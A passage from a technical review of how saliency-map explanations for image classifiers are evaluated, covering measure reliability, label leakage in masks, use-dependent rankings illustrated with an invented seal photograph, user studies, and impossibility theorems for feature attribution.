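$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For precision on ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 on the cats and cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. On the smaller VGG11 network, it stayed below 0.6. A measure that is reliable for one network may therefore be less reliable for another.

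A low alpha matters when choosing a method for a single picture, because the method that does best on average may well not be the best for that picture. Using more pictures can still show which method does best on average.

The other test measures whether the same pictures are hard for every saliency method. Most correlations between methods were below 0.8, except on the mountain dogs, where some methods did badly on the same mosaics. Good precision for one method on a picture is therefore weak evidence that another method will do well on it.

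Fresz and colleagues also computed measures that use negative saliency, meaning evidence against the class. *Specificity*, for example, is the negative share of the saliency on the wrong photographs. These measures were generally more reliable than precision but usually ranked the methods differently. B-cos networks did well on precision but had a specificity close to 0 because their maps contain hardly any negative values.

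### Noise or different targets

When two measures disagree, both may be noisy estimates of the same property, or they may measure different properties. Repeating each measurement helps to tell these cases apart. Psychologists use a standard correction for this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}}$$

Here $r_{XY}$ is the correlation between the two measures, and $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are each measure's correlation with itself when the evaluator repeats it, for instance with different random choices. Suppose two measures correlate at 0.3. If each correlates with its own repetition at only 0.3, the corrected value is 1, and noise could explain the whole disagreement. If each correlates with its own repetition at 0.9, the corrected value is 0.33, and more data won't make the measures agree.

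Measures rank maps of the invented seal photograph differently, even though the photograph contains no noise. *Sensitivity-n*, one of the measures that Gevaert and colleagues use, removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the fall in the score with the sum of the map's values for those pixels. In this example, the regions removed are the two seals and the mark, and the classifier is the seal reader. A map with equal values on both seals and zero on the mark gets a perfect correlation of 1, whether the evaluator removes one region at a time or two. A map that marks only A gets 0.5, but its concentration score is much higher than that of the map marking both seals. Both calculations are exact, so the rankings can only differ because the two measures reward different properties.

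Steady disagreement between measures can also come from a bad replacement value, which distorts a measure in the same way every time. If changing the value makes the disagreement disappear, the value caused it. The correction can't reveal this, because repeating the measurement with the same value repeats the error.

Gevaert and colleagues compared a larger set of measures on eight data sets and reached much the same conclusion as Tomsett and colleagues, that the measures seem to capture different things. This is partly because deletion tests only the top of a ranking, removing the least important pixels first tests only the bottom, and Sensitivity-n tests all of it. Gevaert and colleagues also found that results on one data set may not hold on another, and they recommend running a new benchmark for each use.

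In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) try to make existing measures more reliable. A raw score doesn't show how a map compares with the alternatives, because the same score may be better than nearly every possible map's on one picture and average on another. Evaluators often compare a map with a random one, but a single random map is a noisy standard. Eiras-Franco and colleagues instead rearrange the map's own values to reverse their ranking, then subtract the reversed map's score from the original score. They call the result the *Quality Gap Estimate*.

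They checked the gap on two small data sets where they could score every possible ranking. One has 10 features and so 3,628,800 rankings. The gap put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the raw score, and an evaluator would need more than six random maps to match that. On ImageNet they used a reliability score with a maximum of 1, which requires results to stay stable after a small disturbance of the picture or the network and to change after a severe one. Replacing the random map with the reversed one raised this score from 0.634 to 0.849 for a pixel-removal measure. The replacement made little difference for two measures of overlap with the object.

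Comparing a saliency map with its reverse changes what is measured. Eiras-Franco and colleagues' pixel-removal measure keeps the top-ranked pixels and sets the rest to zero, so it is an insertion score. Reversing the map turns it into a deletion score, and the gap is the difference between the two. They interpret a gap of zero as average quality, but the seal reader's order A, M, B also has a gap of zero, despite its near-perfect insertion score.

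### Randomising the classifier

Severely disturbing the network can also test the maps directly. Gevaert and colleagues describe the best-known version, by Adebayo and colleagues (2018). The evaluator replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced acceptable-looking maps even for networks with random parameters.

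Passing this check proves little, because a map of fresh random noise changes every time and would pass. A correct method could also fail it. In a picture of one object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, so their correct maps could look alike. Fresz and colleagues mention a related criticism, that checks which ignore the task may introduce a selection bias.

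Later work adapted the original pass-or-fail check. The brain-scan study by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the last layer and reported a correlation instead. Keeping the earlier layers intact shows specifically whether a map depends on how the network tells the classes apart. Eiras-Franco and colleagues' reliability score applies the same reasoning to measures. If severely disturbing the network doesn't change a measure's scores and rankings, the measure is probably not responding to the network.

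### Answers hidden in the mask

A region can also score well because its position reveals the class. For example, a collection might contain equal numbers of seal and otter photographs, all with plain water in the corners. One network, the selector, receives the whole photograph and keeps only the top left corner if the animal is a seal, or only the top right corner if it is an otter. A second network, trained on these masked photographs, learns to identify the animal every time. The selected corner therefore scores very well on the usual test of sufficiency, because it is small and predicts the class perfectly, even though it shows only water.

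Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this in a published method called L2X, which trains the selector and the second network together. They let it keep a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and the second network still named 96% of the digits correctly. Each picture has 784 pixels, so there are more than enough positions for the choice of pixel to signal which of the ten digits it is. They also prove that the best solution for this kind of method never keeps more than one pixel if the picture determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalises larger selections.

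Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem through conditional dependence. Let $x_v$ be the visible pixel values and $y$ the class. The explanation *encodes* if the choice of those pixels adds information about the class beyond their values:

$$P(y\mid x_v,\ v\text{ was chosen})\neq P(y\mid x_v)$$

In the example, the probability of a seal is 0.5 given water in the top left corner, and it rises to 1 given that the selector chose this corner. If the selector had shown the seal's face, the face alone would have brought the probability close to 1, so knowing the selector's choice could have raised it only slightly.

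Encoding is harder to notice when the visible features contain real evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. A heart scan is most informative when the patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray is more useful when the level is normal. A selector can show the second network the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others, and never show the troponin level. The prediction depends on that level for every patient, but no explanation includes it. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this *feature leakage*, where the selection reveals the value of a hidden feature, and calls the corner trick *label leakage*.

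Standard saliency methods can also encode information, although they aren't trained to. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested them on artificial data that follow logical rules, so it is known exactly how much information the visible inputs contain. Networks retrained on the masked data were much more accurate than this information alone would allow. Several methods, including Integrated Gradients, rarely encoded anything when the rules were simple, but the masks consistently encoded information when the rules combined inputs in more complicated ways.

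Retraining is a poor way to detect encoding, because the new network can learn the code. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which shows how much the masks reveal about the class. But this test can't distinguish a code from an accurate outline of the object, since a mask in the shape of a seal also reveals the class.

Jethani and colleagues' solution, EVAL-X, trains the evaluating network on pictures in which each pixel has an even chance of being hidden, whatever the picture shows. The positions of the hidden pixels are therefore unrelated to the class, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from them and must use the visible values. An ideal EVAL-X network shown only a corner of water would give "seal" a probability of 0.5.

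A real network may not reach this ideal for small regions. With 784 pixels, random hiding leaves about 392 visible, give or take 14. An explanation that keeps 5% of the image leaves 39 visible, and the network will almost never have seen so few in training.

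## How the intended use decides which region is best

A measure can pass all these checks and still give the highest score to the wrong region for the person who needs the explanation. The invented seal photograph shows this clearly because we know both classifiers' exact rules and the measurements have no noise.

### Two uses, opposite rankings

Suppose a wildlife agency runs the seal reader on pictures from a remote camera and sends the sightings over a slow satellite link. To save bandwidth, it wants the smallest crop that scores at least 0.90 for "seal". A crop of seal A scores 0.90 and covers 10% of the photograph. A crop of both seals scores 0.95 but covers 60%, so the crop of seal A is the better region for this purpose.

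A photographer wants to publish the same picture without the seal reader detecting the animals, and asks which part to cover. Covering A alone leaves the score at 0.90, so the seal reader still detects a seal. Covering both A and B lowers the score to 0.10, so A with B is the better region for the photographer.

Now take any score $Q$ that depends only on the region, the classifier and the photograph:

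- If $Q(A)>Q(A\text{ with }B)$, the score misleads the photographer.
- If $Q(A)<Q(A\text{ with }B)$, it misleads the agency.
- If the two are equal, it gives neither of them an answer, although each needs one.

Therefore, no score that ignores the use can agree with both, however $Q$ is computed. Reporting two scores would help, but someone would then have to choose between them based on the use.

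Some rankings would be wrong for both people, such as any that put the photographer's mark M above both A and A with B. M is useless to both of them because the seal reader gives it 0.10 on its own, and covering it leaves the score at 0.95. With the mark reader, the two people's needs don't conflict, because M is both the smallest crop that keeps the decision and the smallest part to cover.

The conflict arises because either seal alone is sufficient evidence. Such redundancy is common in real photographs, since most of the pictures Chockler and colleagues tested had more than one sufficient region.

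### Matching the measure to the use

Other uses need other measures, and often a different replacement value.

| Use | Fitting measure | Replacement value | Best region in the seal photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the smallest crop that keeps the decision | Area, among crops that reach the required score | None if the recipient's classifier gets a resized crop | A |
| Hiding enough to overturn the decision | Area of the smallest region whose removal changes the class | The actual cover, such as a black bar | A with B |
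| Exposing a shortcut | Change in score when the suspected feature disappears, or appears in other pictures | Realistic content without the feature, such as water | M, for the mark reader |
| Locating objects | Overlap with an outline that people drew | None, since the classifier doesn't run again | A with B |
| Contesting a decision | Whether correcting the marked part would reverse the decision | The correct content, or that of a case that just passes | Whichever part is wrong, if correcting it changes the class |
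| Predicting when the classifier errs | How well people predict its output on new pictures | None | No single region, because people need to see a pattern across pictures |
| Explaining "seal" rather than "otter" | Fall in the gap between the raw scores of the two classes | The matching parts of an otter | The parts that differ, such as the faces |

An effect that distorts a test for one use can be part of what another use needs to measure. A black bar can change a classifier's output just by looking strange, which makes it hard to tell what evidence the bar removed. But if a photographer is going to publish the picture with the bar, the test should include the classifier's response to the bar itself.

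Removing the feature from one picture may not be enough to expose a shortcut. A classifier that accepted either a seal or the mark would keep its score if the mark alone disappeared. Adding the mark to a picture of empty water would reveal the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test by pasting a source tag onto a picture of a car.

### "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions about a classification along two axes, whether the question names an alternative ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" or just "why a husky?") and how broad the class is ("husky" or "dog"). Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu without helping to separate a dog from a cat. A map that highlights the fur can therefore be right for one question and wrong for another about the same picture and classifier.

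They propose four measures for such questions. To test a map for "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", they black out the highest-valued 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they compute

$$P_{\text{shih-tzu}}-P_{\text{husky}}$$

and they take the area under the resulting curve. A high value is supposed to mean that the map marked what favoured "husky" over "shih-tzu".

The difference between two probabilities can also rise for an unrelated reason. Suppose a classifier gives "husky" 0.90, "shih-tzu" 0.09 and "wolf" 0.01. If hiding some pixels raises only the raw score for "wolf", until its probability reaches 0.90, "husky" falls to about 0.09 and "shih-tzu" to about 0.01. The difference rises from −0.81 to −0.08, although the classifier still considers a husky ten times as likely as a shih-tzu. The difference between the raw scores doesn't have this problem, since

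$$S_{\text{husky}}-S_{\text{shih-tzu}}=\log\frac{P_{\text{husky}}}{P_{\text{shih-tzu}}}$$

and other classes don't affect the ratio. Elisha and colleagues chose probabilities because they are bounded and easier to interpret, but raw scores fit this question better.

They report similar trends when they blurred pixels or added noise instead of blacking them out. All of these replacements show what the classifier does without the husky's features. But none makes the husky look like a shih-tzu, so they don't show what the classifier would do if a shih-tzu's features replaced the husky's.

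### The claim that a region stands for

A marked region can mean that this part of the image is enough for the decision, or that the decision depends on it. For seal A and the seal reader, the first claim is true and the second is false. Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree because explanations leave this sort of choice open.

They first prove that three common measures can reverse one another's rankings. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the selected features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the selected features are missing, so higher is better. *Infidelity* treats the map's values as predictions of how much the score will fall:

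$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the map, $s$ the classifier score, $x$ the input and $I$ the change that the evaluator subtracts from $x$. The formula averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual drops in the score, so a lower value is better.

The proof needs only one example, the constructed score with four features. Infidelity is an average over removing each of the four features on its own, while the other two measures use each map's top two features. Results are scaled so that the full input scores 1.

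| Map values for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each measure ranks a different map first, so any two measures rank some pair of maps in opposite orders. This shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they do in practice.

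Shanklin and colleagues then break a measure down into three choices:

- *Comparisons:* which altered inputs to run the classifier on.
- *Assessment:* which response counts in the explanation's favour.
- *Aggregation:* how to combine the results into one number.

They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, including AOPC and insertion. AOPC and comprehensiveness share the same assessment, the fall in the score, and both take an average. The two differ only in their comparisons, since comprehensiveness removes one set of features while AOPC removes larger and larger sets.

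The choice of comparisons can change which map is best. If an evaluator removes one region at a time from the seal photograph, a map with 0.05 on each seal and zero on M has an infidelity of zero for the seal reader, which is perfect. If the evaluator only removes both seals together, the score falls by 0.85, so a map with 0.425 on each seal is perfect. Each map does badly on the other test, since the first predicts a fall of 0.10 when both seals are removed (the actual fall is 0.85) and the second predicts 0.425 when only one is removed (the actual fall is 0.05).

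Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why measures disagree. People might have rival ideas of faithfulness, the measures might be imperfect estimates of one quantity, or faithfulness might be a shared but incomplete requirement. They favour the third reason. They think the same standard always applies, that a claim about the classifier must match its behaviour, but that the explanation's use has to determine what the claim is.

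The standard is shared partly because their framework covers only measures that compare a fixed classifier's scores on original and altered inputs. It leaves out ROAR, which retrains the classifier, and the rival view that an explanation is faithful only if it follows the network's internal computation. Within these limits, their account fits the seal photograph well, because the agency and the photographer don't disagree about how the seal reader behaves but need different facts about it.

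### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to credit denials, where the law specifies part of an explanation's use. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice stating the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

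Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons. It compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, and switches factors from the reference's values to the applicant's. A factor's contribution is the change in the log-odds of default when that factor switches, averaged over every possible order of switching. The notice names the factors with the largest contributions.

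The reference applicant supplies the replacement values. The researchers' example uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant who would only just be approved, because refused applicants need to know what separated them from approval, not from an excellent credit record. Official guidance on the notices includes a similar comparison, with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

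Factors that act together are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only in combination. Delinquency independently adds 3, and credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Averaging each factor's contribution over all orders in which the factors can be added splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

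Yet correcting either entry in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than any other single correction. Suppose the applicant needs a reduction of 3.5 to be approved, and the record of credit use is wrong. Correcting that entry would reverse the refusal, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this problem but create another. If an applicant has two bad factors and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear important, as with the two seals. The applicant needs to know about both factors as a pair, which can't be shown in a ranked list of single factors. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports a reference close to the approval boundary, but doesn't settle how to treat combined factors.

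### Saliency cards

People who choose a saliency method face similar conflicts. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations of them. They found that evaluations usually assume every method should meet certain standards. They propose instead to document each method on a *saliency card*, a standard summary of ten attributes covering how the method works, how its maps respond to changes in the model or data, and how people perceive the result.

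Some of the nine users interviewed wanted opposite things. A radiologist worried about methods that give a slightly different map each time, because a small area of a scan can decide a diagnosis. A developer looking for shortcuts in a model was interested in such methods, because different runs might reveal different sets of features the model could be using. If a method marked seal A on one run and seal B on the next, the radiologist would distrust it, while the developer would learn that the classifier has two sufficient regions.

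The radiologist's case also shows why a default replacement value can be dangerous. Black pixels can indicate a fracture in an X-ray. Integrated Gradients with an all-black reference image gives those pixels no importance, so the map would leave out the fracture even if the classifier relied on it.

Before seeing the cards, the users tended to choose popular or familiar methods. With the cards, they could set priorities for their own task and compare methods. The interviews don't show whether the methods they preferred would have led to better diagnoses or revealed more shortcuts.

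### Whether maps help people do a task

One can test whether an explanation is useful by giving it to people and measuring how well they do the task. This differs from checking whether the map matches what people consider relevant. A map that marks an unexpected background might help people a great deal even though it matches poorly.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users and 11 experts to judge whether a ResNet-34 had classified pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted class and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or an extremal perturbation map, which marks the region of a given size that best preserves the classifier's score. Others also saw a heatmap from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier, or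 the three most similar training pictures of the predicted class.

The table gives the lay users' average accuracy on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures altered to fool the classifier.

| Extra information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

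On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation maps or similar pictures than with no explanation. But when Nguyen and colleagues looked only at unaltered pictures and weighted them by how often each kind occurs, heatmaps helped on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8%.

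The object finder did about as well as the real explanations, although its heatmaps contain no information about the classifier. It may have helped by drawing attention to the object, so that people could identify it for themselves. Better performance on this task is therefore not evidence that a map describes the classifier accurately.

Overlap with annotated boxes also predicted performance poorly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three measures of agreement correlated with user accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22, and in the other comparisons the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues used only correctly classified pictures for this analysis, so it shows how often people accepted a correct answer but not whether well-placed maps help them catch mistakes.

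The result was similar for experts. Six who used similar pictures averaged 76.7% and five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, but these groups are too small for firm conclusions.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested understanding more directly. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the participation checks. In each of three sessions, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new pictures without maps. The *utility* score is their accuracy divided by that of people who never saw a map, combined over the three sessions, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

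In one task, participants had to discover a bias in the classifier, which told huskies from wolves by the background. In another, they had to learn how a classifier distinguished two families of leaves. In the third, they had to understand why a ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Hiding one square at a time | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
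| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM was clearly the best method for finding the background bias. Plain gradients tied for the best average on leaves, but the methods differed little there, so this is weaker evidence that the ranking reverses. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues also calculated deletion scores for the maps and found that better scores did not predict higher utility. If anything, the relationship was weakly negative, though with only six methods and three tasks, that trend may well be due to chance. The result shows that a map can do well on the deletion test without helping people learn a rule they can apply to other pictures. It does not show that deletion is a bad measure of what the classifier relied on in one picture.

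The fox task suggests one reason for this. A map can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether it used their shape, size or colour. If both kinds of fox have the important features in the same place, knowing where they are helps little. Colin and colleagues found that methods were less useful when the marked parts of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation.

People can also use maps to estimate how often a classifier is right. In one online experiment, 168 people, nearly all with degrees in information technology, looked at three maps for each of 12 classes and estimated a ResNet50's accuracy on each class. Their estimates were off by about 18 percentage points on average with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven numerical measures, including deletion, but Grad-CAM helped people more.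 Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may have come from the display, since only its maps were laid over a clearly visible copy of the photograph.

The numerical measures were of some use in this experiment. With guided backpropagation and LIME, people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better deletion scores. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, they made better estimates when more of the saliency was inside the annotated box. With LIME, however, better insertion scores went with worse estimates. With only 12 classes, a few unusual ones could have produced some of these patterns.

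### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor who suspects that a classifier uses a watermark can look for the watermark on the saliency map. Finding a shortcut is much harder when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background planted as a shortcut.

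They first confirmed that the networks used the shortcuts by adding each shortcut to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the class linked with the shortcut. They treated a network as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity for which two identical images score 1. For plain gradient maps of hand X-rays with the tag, the results were:

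- 0.65 between a faulty network's map of a tagged picture and a map marking only the tag
- 0.56 for the same comparison with a normal network
- 0.37 between faulty and normal networks' maps of pictures without the tag.

The first two numbers are close, so a marked tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Clark and colleagues found a similar result with watermarks on images of cats and dogs.

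Adebayo and colleagues take the similarity score of 0.37 as further evidence that maps don't reveal unknown shortcuts to users. On their own scale this score means weak similarity, so the maps of faulty and normal networks did look different. But an auditor usually has only one network and can't make this comparison. And if none of the pictures contains the tag, no map can mark it.

Their experiment with 200 people is more convincing. Participants saw predictions with one of three kinds of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only half the groups knew about the possible shortcuts. Among those who didn't know, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps may have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. People who knew about the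 shortcuts also gave a median of 3 with SmoothGrad. Only those who knew about the shortcuts and used a method that tests for named concepts gave a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare very different types of explanation on this task.

Measuring how closely a map matches the outline of a planted shortcut would be a poor substitute for such tests. M covers 2% of the seal photograph, so a blank map differs from the correct outline by only 0.02 per pixel on average. A map that marked M and another 3% of the picture would differ by 0.03 and score worse, although only that map could alert an auditor.

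### Testing the classifier directly

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods cannot reliably answer certain questions at all. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the input and its average output for the reference inputs:

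$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the value for feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of reference inputs. A method is *linear* if each feature gets the value it would get on its own whenever the classifier is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added.

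Suppose someone uses such a method to decide whether changing a feature slightly would change the output. *Sensitivity* is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and *specificity* is the probability of correctly reporting that there is none. The theorem states that, in the worst case,

$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing does just as well. Tossing a coin, for example, gives 0.5 for both.

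For example, suppose a classifier's only input is one pixel, and its output is 0.1 when the pixel is black and 0.9 at the pixel's actual brightness. With black as the reference, every complete method gives the pixel 0.8, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around the actual brightness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with many features, because a flexible classifier can behave in any way near the input and a feature can still get any given value, depending on how the classifier behaves further away.

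The theorem is about the worst case among all classifiers a flexible network could represent. Training might rarely produce such cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. On image data, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. However, each feature was a single pixel whose value changed by at most 10% of its range, so the result doesn't show that these methods fail to find whole regions, such as a seal or a watermark.

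The theorem also allows some methods to answer some questions. For example, plain gradients reliably show whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output, even though they do badly on many removal tests.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the classifier repeatedly to carry it out. For example, one can test whether a network uses a watermark by altering the watermark and checking whether the output changes. In the seal photograph, hiding M leaves the seal reader's score at 0.95 but lowers the mark reader's to 0.10, so this one test distinguishes the two classifiers. Covering each seal separately, then both together, also answers the photographer's question.

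Direct testing becomes impractical when there are too many combinations of regions to hide. A saliency map can narrow them to a few to try. If a region found this way passes the test that matters for the task, the map's scores on other measures matter little. The person running the test still has to choose which question it should answer and what value should replace the hidden regions.

### Two objections

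A and A with B serve different purposes, but a region that is both sufficient and destroying might seem to be a compromise that suits everyone. For the seal reader this region is A with B, because showing it alone keeps the decision and hiding it ends the decision.

The region that passes both tests doesn't suit the agency, which would have to send a crop six times as large as necessary. If the classifier needs both seals, that region is again A with B, which doesn't suit the photographer, who would only need to cover A. Real pictures can have a similar problem. In Kelly and Chockler's experiments, regions that passed both tests and also matched the original confidence were on average many times larger than sufficient ones.

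A combined region is still a sensible default when the reader's purpose is unknown, because it is less likely to leave out important evidence. But it doesn't show that one seal would have been enough. Showing A alone and A with B as separate regions, each labeled with the test it passes, gives the reader more information.

An explanation must be faithful before it can serve any use, because one that misdescribes the classifier is no basis for an audit or an appeal, however helpful people find it. This rules out M as an explanation of the seal reader's decision, but it doesn't decide between A and A with B. A is enough for the decision, and hiding A and B together ends it. Both statements are true of the seal reader, so both explanations are faithful, and the agency and the photographer each need only one of them.

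A fully faithful explanation would arguably include both facts. This is feasible for three regions, because a table of all eight combinations would describe the seal reader's responses completely and serve both people. For a real network, though, a complete description would be more like a printout of its parameters, as Boggust and colleagues put it. Any explanation short enough to read must leave out most facts about the classifier, and which ones it can safely leave out depends on the reader's purpose.
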